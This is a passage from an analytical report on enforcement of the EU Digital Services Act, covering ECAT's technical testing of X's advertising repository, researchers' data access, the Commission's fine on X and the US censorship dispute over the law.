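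Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that none had yet received data. A Commission official said that the process was improving as guidance developed. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the Commission and several national coordinators met the platforms on 19 May to prepare for the first requests.

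The platforms are not to blame for the rejected TikTok application, because a regulator refused it. They have more control over public data. The DSA does not define "publicly accessible", so platforms can decide which formats, account types and historical records to include. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers received less than ordinary users could see. Platforms also turn applicants down by reading the purpose of studying systemic risk narrowly. (The Commission's fine against X was partly for obstructing this kind of access.)

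A lack of funding makes the problem worse. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help that applying for data takes. Well-funded institutions will probably get access first. For now the Commission has little independent research using non-public data to compare with the platforms' reports, so ECAT has to do more of the checking.

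### What ECAT publishes

Little of the published criticism is about ECAT itself. But Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch told FedScoop in 2024 that ECAT's papers did not draw on its "privileged access to platforms", though she said there might be legal reasons for this. She described the papers as mostly systematic reviews and traditional academic work, useful but not groundbreaking. She also saw a benefit in having researchers in the same building as the people who support investigations.

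ECAT's best-known later publication on auditing fits her description. The 2025 review, as the European Commission summarises it, sorts existing studies into four types:

- studies that uncover a risk, often starting from something users or journalists have noticed
- studies that vary an algorithm's inputs to work out how it behaves
- studies of how the design of an interface influences users
- studies that measure a risk statistically, for example how often certain users see harmful content

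This review is a practical guide for anyone planning an audit, but it contains no new tests of a platform. It identifies limited visibility into platforms' internal audits as a gap in the field.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's news page for late 2026 lists similar work, including abstracts from a workshop on children's experience online, a study of how young people use AI chatbots for emotional support, and a report on media coverage of phone bans in schools. It also lists publications that help platforms identify risks and choose countermeasures. None of the summaries mentions data from an investigation, so on this evidence Helming's criticism still holds.

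The European Commission's decision on X gives a better view of ECAT's investigative work. The text is marked "sensitive" and for distribution on a "need to know" basis, but it is on the US House Judiciary Committee's website. The decision credits ECAT with two images from X's advertising repository, a downloaded spreadsheet and an error message. The spreadsheet has the same file number as the "Technical Analysis" on which the Commission bases most of its findings about the repository, so ECAT probably did at least some of the testing.

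In the tests, every search of the repository took at least three minutes and 20 seconds, however small the result. The user's browser checked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and the testers found that it appeared only after exactly 100 checks. When they sent the checks in quick succession, the report arrived in about 15 seconds. X blamed technical constraints, but the Commission concluded that the delay was deliberate. The testers also found that a separate 13-gigabyte file of commercial posts repeated every entry at least 57 times, which made it too large to open with ordinary software.

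Outside researchers found some of the same problems. In a French study that the decision cites, only 58% of a sample of 250 advertisements appeared in the repository. The Commission also checked one large advertiser in Germany and found more than 260 advertisements in May 2024 but none in June, although both checks covered the same period. X later objected that the French sample was too limited.

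### Secrecy during and after a case

X could check this work under tight conditions, but the public had no comparable access. The Commission gave X the documents cited in the preliminary findings, and X's outside advisers had five working days to examine the full file in a room at DG CONNECT. X complained that this access was not enough for it to defend itself.

There are good reasons to keep ECAT's work confidential during an investigation. A company should be able to answer an accusation before the evidence against it becomes public, and ECAT may handle trade secrets. A platform that knew how ECAT's test accounts behaved could also recognise them and show them a cleaner feed. The EU's general law on access to documents lets the Commission refuse to release documents if doing so would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest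 in disclosure.

These reasons weaken once the Commission has made its decision. By then, the company has seen the main evidence. Even with X's confidential details blacked out, the X decision describes the repository tests closely enough for a programmer to repeat them. Publication also need not help a platform cheat. X says it fixed the fault in its API on 13 July 2024, the day after the Commission adopted its preliminary findings.

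Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders look for material that contradicts the Commission's findings. The file on X included an early note from the German regulator, which considered X's explanation of its blue check mark transparent. The Commission thought the note too preliminary to include in its findings and concluded that information on a help page did not make the badge less deceptive. That is a reasonable answer, but readers can judge it only if they know about the note.

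Article 80 of the DSA requires the Commission to publish the "main content" of its decisions, which need not include ECAT's methods. The case for publishing more is strongest for recommender systems, because small choices about how a test account behaves can change the result. Once a case closes, ECAT could publish a test's design, measurements and margin of error while withholding details that would identify accounts still in use.

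## The view that the DSA is censorship, and the Commission's answer

US Republicans think the Commission should not be supervising online speech at all, so faster cases and better evidence would not satisfy them. They make their case most fully in two staff reports from the House Judiciary Committee, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). The committee, chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed ten technology companies for records of their dealings with European officials, and the companies handed over emails, agendas and notes of private meetings.

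The DSA requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks", a term the committee considers vague enough to cover lawful political speech. The committee says Commission officials privately press companies to tighten their content rules, and the companies know the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their turnover. Because a platform usually has one set of rules for the whole world, the committee argues that the DSA deprives Americans of speech that their own constitution protects.

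The main text of the House Judiciary Committee's 2025 report does not mention ECAT, and neither does the executive summary of its 2026 report. The committee criticizes DG CONNECT and the commissioners above it. But it does cite a remark about recommender systems, which ECAT studies. According to a Google employee's notes of a March 2024 event, DG CONNECT's deputy head, Renate Nikolay, said the DSA gave the Commission "control of recommender systems" and that this was not enough. The committee treats the remark as an admission that the law exists to control political debate. Nikolay may only have meant regulatory oversight, and the notes are someone else's summary of what was said. But if the committee is right, ECAT supplies the technical skill for that control.

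### One set of rules for the whole world

Meta and YouTube say publicly that their content rules apply everywhere. TikTok began rewriting its worldwide rules in 2023 and, in an internal summary from March 2024, described the changes as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment" and "media presented out of context". This is the best evidence in either report, because TikTok itself gave the DSA as its reason.

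The House Judiciary Committee's Democratic minority answered the first report with *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*. They argue that the DSA does not make any company change its worldwide rules, since a platform can apply a decision in Finland without affecting users in the United States. The Republicans consider this impractical because platforms would have to track each user's location, people could get around the rules with a VPN (software that disguises where they are), and small companies could not afford it.

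Yet the 2025 report itself contains examples of platforms doing this. It describes three political posts that national authorities flagged:

- a Polish post calling electric cars neither ecological nor economical
- a satirical post about French immigration policy after a knife attack
- a German post saying "deport the whole lot of them" about a Syrian family

By the House Judiciary Committee's own account, the platforms refused to remove the Polish and French posts outside the country that asked. The German post has disappeared, for unknown reasons. The French police also sent their request in June 2023, before the DSA applied to X. (The Democrats overstate their case too. They say the platforms left up all but one of the posts, but the Republican report doesn't say whether X hid the French one within France.)

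So the DSA did not force TikTok to use one set of rules worldwide. American users can still be affected, however, because a company that finds a single set of rules cheaper will keep choosing it. A 2019 judgment of the EU's top court also allows national courts to order the worldwide removal of content, although the committee concedes that such orders have been uncommon.

### Lawful speech as a systemic risk

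In a February 2025 letter to Jordan, which the House Judiciary Committee published, Virkkunen wrote that the DSA "does not regulate speech". National law and other EU laws, not the DSA, define illegal content. Virkkunen added that the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful speech, and that a platform must explain a removal and let the user challenge it.

The committee points to Article 34, which covers negative effects on elections and civic discourse, and to recital 84, under which platforms should consider misleading content and information that "is not illegal". A recital is part of a law's preamble, so it guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. But in an August 2024 letter to Jordan, Virkkunen's predecessor, Breton, wrote that the largest platforms must assess societal risks, including disinformation, and take measures against them.

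Virkkunen is right that no article orders a platform to delete a lawful post, and a platform could add a label or change its recommender system. But a duty to reduce the risk from a type of lawful content still regulates content, and a company that fears a fine may find removal the easiest way to show it has acted. In March 2024, for example, the Commission sent TikTok a formal request for information about AI-generated content, mentioning possible negative effects on "human dignity". According to the House Judiciary Committee, TikTok replied that it planned "large scale moderation" of such content and would demote what it judged "potentially misleading".

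Jóźwiak criticises the same vagueness for a different reason. She worries that the Commission will struggle to enforce unclear duties, while the Republicans fear that platforms will comply with them too eagerly. Both could happen, depending on the company.

The House Judiciary Committee Democrats cite Commission figures showing that platforms take more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative to enforce their own terms, while orders from authorities account for less than 0.001% of removals. These figures rebut the claim that governments are ordering removals on a large scale, but not the claim about worldwide rules, because the 99% would include removals that result from a platform changing its terms under EU pressure. The Democrats accept that there may be legitimate concerns about platforms removing too much in future.

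The right to appeal has a similar limit. By the Commission's count, platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, which is a substantial protection for people whose posts were removed by mistake. But if a platform has tightened its rule, the removal is correct under that rule and an appeal will probably fail. Americans do not get the DSA's right of appeal, because the law protects users in the EU.

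### What happened in closed meetings

The 2025 report highlights a Commission workshop held in Brussels on 7 May 2025. About 200 people from platforms, regulators, campaign groups and universities discussed how a fictional "platform Delta" should assess risks. The Commission announced the workshop publicly but told participants not to describe the scenarios. In one scenario, a user posted "we need to take back our country", and the Commission's paper classed comments like this as coded language and illegal hate speech. The House Judiciary Committee concludes that simply posting the phrase may be illegal in Europe.

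That conclusion leaves out most of the scenario. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats point out that the same user had posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly sent harassing messages to a 16-year-old girl. The committee also objects to a question about memes that spread hate speech, but another question on the same list was how Delta could assess the risk of moderating posts wrongly. The call to remove everything "hateful and harmful" came from the campaign group Access Now, as paraphrased by a platform employee. The Commission did recommend "continuous review of community guidelines" as a best practice, but the committee inserts the word "global" in brackets when it quotes this in the summary of its 2026 report.

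The 2026 report's figure of more than 100 refers to meetings, not demands. At least 94 took place between 2022 and 2024 among signatories of the EU's disinformation code, which platforms join voluntarily. The busiest group, which dealt with crises, met at least 30 times, and at least 13 of those meetings touched on platforms' content rules. The House Judiciary Committee itself describes the meetings as giving officials an "opportunity" to apply pressure.

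Other documents are harder to dismiss. In June 2023, when the Commission proposed a new group on generative AI, a Google employee wrote that the company didn't "really have a choice" about joining. In December 2022, Commission staff asked YouTube, Twitter and TikTok to look into an American documentary about vaccines and reply in writing. YouTube answered that it had removed the film. It may have been applying its own rules on vaccine misinformation, but the Commission had drawn its attention to a specific film, which is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's description of the Commission as "content-agnostic".

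The documentary, like most of the committee's Covid-19 examples, dates from before August 2023, when the Commission could first enforce the DSA against the largest platforms. The committee replies that companies knew the law was coming and had reason to please their future regulator. That is plausible, but it makes the DSA's effect harder to separate from that of ordinary government lobbying.

After August 2023, the Commission could back its pressure on platforms with fines. Its election guidelines and the disinformation code are not binding. But according to Meta's notes from March 2024, Prabhat Agarwal, the head of the Commission's DSA enforcement unit, told platforms that if they departed from the guidelines they would need "alternative measures that are equal or better". In September 2024, Nikolay told signatories that the Commission could consider a refusal to join the code when judging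 compliance.

A platform can therefore refuse, but it must justify this to the authority that can fine it. X left the code in May 2023, and the committee regards the Commission's later inquiry into Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, as retaliation. However, the Commission did not fine X over Community Notes in 2025.

The replies do not address this informal pressure. A company can challenge a Commission fine in court, but if an official hints in a meeting that it should change its rules, there may be no decision to challenge, and the users whose posts it later removes were not at the meeting. Publishing agendas and minutes would at least let outsiders see what officials asked for.

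### Breton's letter to Musk

The best-known example of informal pressure is a public letter Breton sent to Elon Musk on 12 August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned of "spillovers" into the EU, raised the possibility of interim measures and promised to "make full use of our toolbox" if necessary.

Nine days later Breton told Jordan that the letter concerned the expected surge in users and expressed no opinion on the interview. He wrote that any other platform would have received a similar reminder in similar circumstances. The House Judiciary Committee replies that it knows of no such letter about any other live political event in the United States.

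The Commission distanced itself from the letter, and according to news reports, Breton had not cleared it. But Breton wrote his explanation to Jordan on Commission letterhead and described what "we" would do. Another senior official also raised American politics. In May 2024, before Vice-President Věra Jourová met TikTok's chief executive in California, TikTok asked whether they would discuss just the EU elections or the American one as well. The Commission answered "both", according to the House Judiciary Committee.

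Breton resigned in September 2024, and the Commission later fined X on grounds unrelated to the interview. The Commission's account may explain how the letter came to be sent, but it doesn't explain what would stop another commissioner from sending one. Companies also can't tell in advance which warnings the Commission will act on.

### The fine against X

The €120 million fine of December 2025 is a useful test, because it shows what the Commission punished when it first used its power. It had three grounds:

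- **The blue checkmark.** X sells a badge that used to show that Twitter had checked who was behind an account. The Commission found that this deceives users.
- **The advertising repository.** X's repository was slow and incomplete, as the tests in the Commission's decision showed.
- **Researchers' access.** X obstructed researchers who wanted publicly accessible data.

The Commission says none of the three has to do with content, and on the face of the decision this is correct. X could comply with all of them without removing any posts. The House Judiciary Committee calls the case "obviously pretextual" and says the Commission wanted to punish X for defending free speech. But the Commission has pursued other companies over similar duties. On the day it fined X, it accepted commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising repository.

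The size of the fine also gives the committee's argument little support. In 2025 the committee cited reports that the fine could exceed $1 billion. In 2026 it described the much smaller actual fine as slightly below the legal limit of 6% of global revenue, which would mean revenue of little more than €2 billion. The fine would be a far smaller percentage of the combined revenue of all the businesses Musk controls.

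The committee's objection about territory is stronger. The committee says the decision requires X to give American data to researchers around the world. The data is already public, and researchers may use it only to study risks in the EU, but an American post can contribute to those risks if Europeans see it. The DSA therefore does reach information from the United States, though giving a researcher access to a public post is very different from suppressing it.

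The committee also says the Commission threatened to ban X from the EU, but a misleading badge seems unlikely to meet the DSA's strict test for blocking a service.

The fine cannot settle the wider argument, though, because the Commission left open the most contentious part of its 2023 investigation, which concerns illegal content and X's measures against "information manipulation", including Community Notes. A penalty on those grounds would be much closer to what the Republicans fear.

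Two challenges to the fine are before the General Court. X's companies brought Case T-114/26, and Musk, whom the Commission held liable together with them, brought Case T-121/26. When X announced its challenge in February 2026, it accused the Commission of investigating superficially, making procedural errors and breaching X's right to defend itself.

On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join both pending cases in support of X and Musk, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). To be admitted, the government must show an interest in the result. The department calls the litigation the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach the General Court.

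The US Department of Justice argues mainly about jurisdiction and company law. It says the Commission claimed jurisdiction over American companies that were not present or operating in the EU, and that it wrongly looked past X's corporate structure to Musk and unrelated businesses. The first point is weak for the platform itself, since X had reported more than 105 million users in the EU. The second is more serious because the DSA places its duties on the "provider" of a service, whereas EU competition law has long let the Commission fine a parent company for what its subsidiary does. The judges may have to decide whether "provider" can include Musk personally. If they annul the fine on that ground, they will not have ruled on whether the DSA is censorship.

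### Tariffs, visas and trade law

Industry also complains about the cost of EU rules. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared EU fines on American technology companies to tariffs. The committee similarly calls the cost of compliance an "extraterritorial tax", and cites an estimate of $97.6 billion a year from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. That figure covers EU regulation generally, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of the DSA.

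The House Judiciary Committee also argues that the EU set the threshold of 45 million users to catch American companies and spare European ones. Thirteen of the first 17 very large platforms were American. Spotify, which is Swedish, avoids the stricter duties through a generous calculation that counts only podcast listeners and excludes people who use it just for music. But the committee overlooks Zalando, a German fashion retailer, when it says that Booking.com is the only European platform on the list apart from pornography sites. The comparison with tariffs also does not fit the fines well, since the two largest under the DSA went to the Chinese platforms AliExpress and Temu.

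The US government moved from complaints to sanctions on 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the X decision. It imposed visa restrictions on Breton and four European campaigners, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor. The campaigners included the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

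HateAid is a "trusted flagger" under the DSA, so platforms must prioritise its reports of illegal content. The committee sees such groups as part of the censorship system and notes that HateAid was in litigation with X. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats answer that the platform alone decides whether to remove what a flagger reports. Breton had been in charge of enforcement, whereas the campaigners could report posts and publish research but could not fine anyone.

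In July 2026 the US announced a trade investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, after the Commission fined Google under an EU law other than the DSA. Section 301 allows the Office of the US Trade Representative to impose tariffs or other restrictions in response to foreign practices it finds unfair. The office generally has 12 months from the start of an investigation to reach a finding, so DSA cases could proceed under the threat of these measures well into 2027.

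The Commission condemned the visa restrictions and says the EU has a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its own territory. It has also dismissed the censorship allegations as "pure nonsense". The sovereignty argument is sound within the EU, but it does not address effects elsewhere. The dismissal is too sweeping, given what officials asked of platforms in private.

The Commission has also kept pursuing cases against American companies. It began its investigation of Grok about a month after the visa restrictions, and in 2026 it sent Meta preliminary findings on underage users and on scam advertisements. But X is still the only American company it is known to have fined under the DSA, which gives some support to critics who suspect that Washington's pressure slows enforcement.
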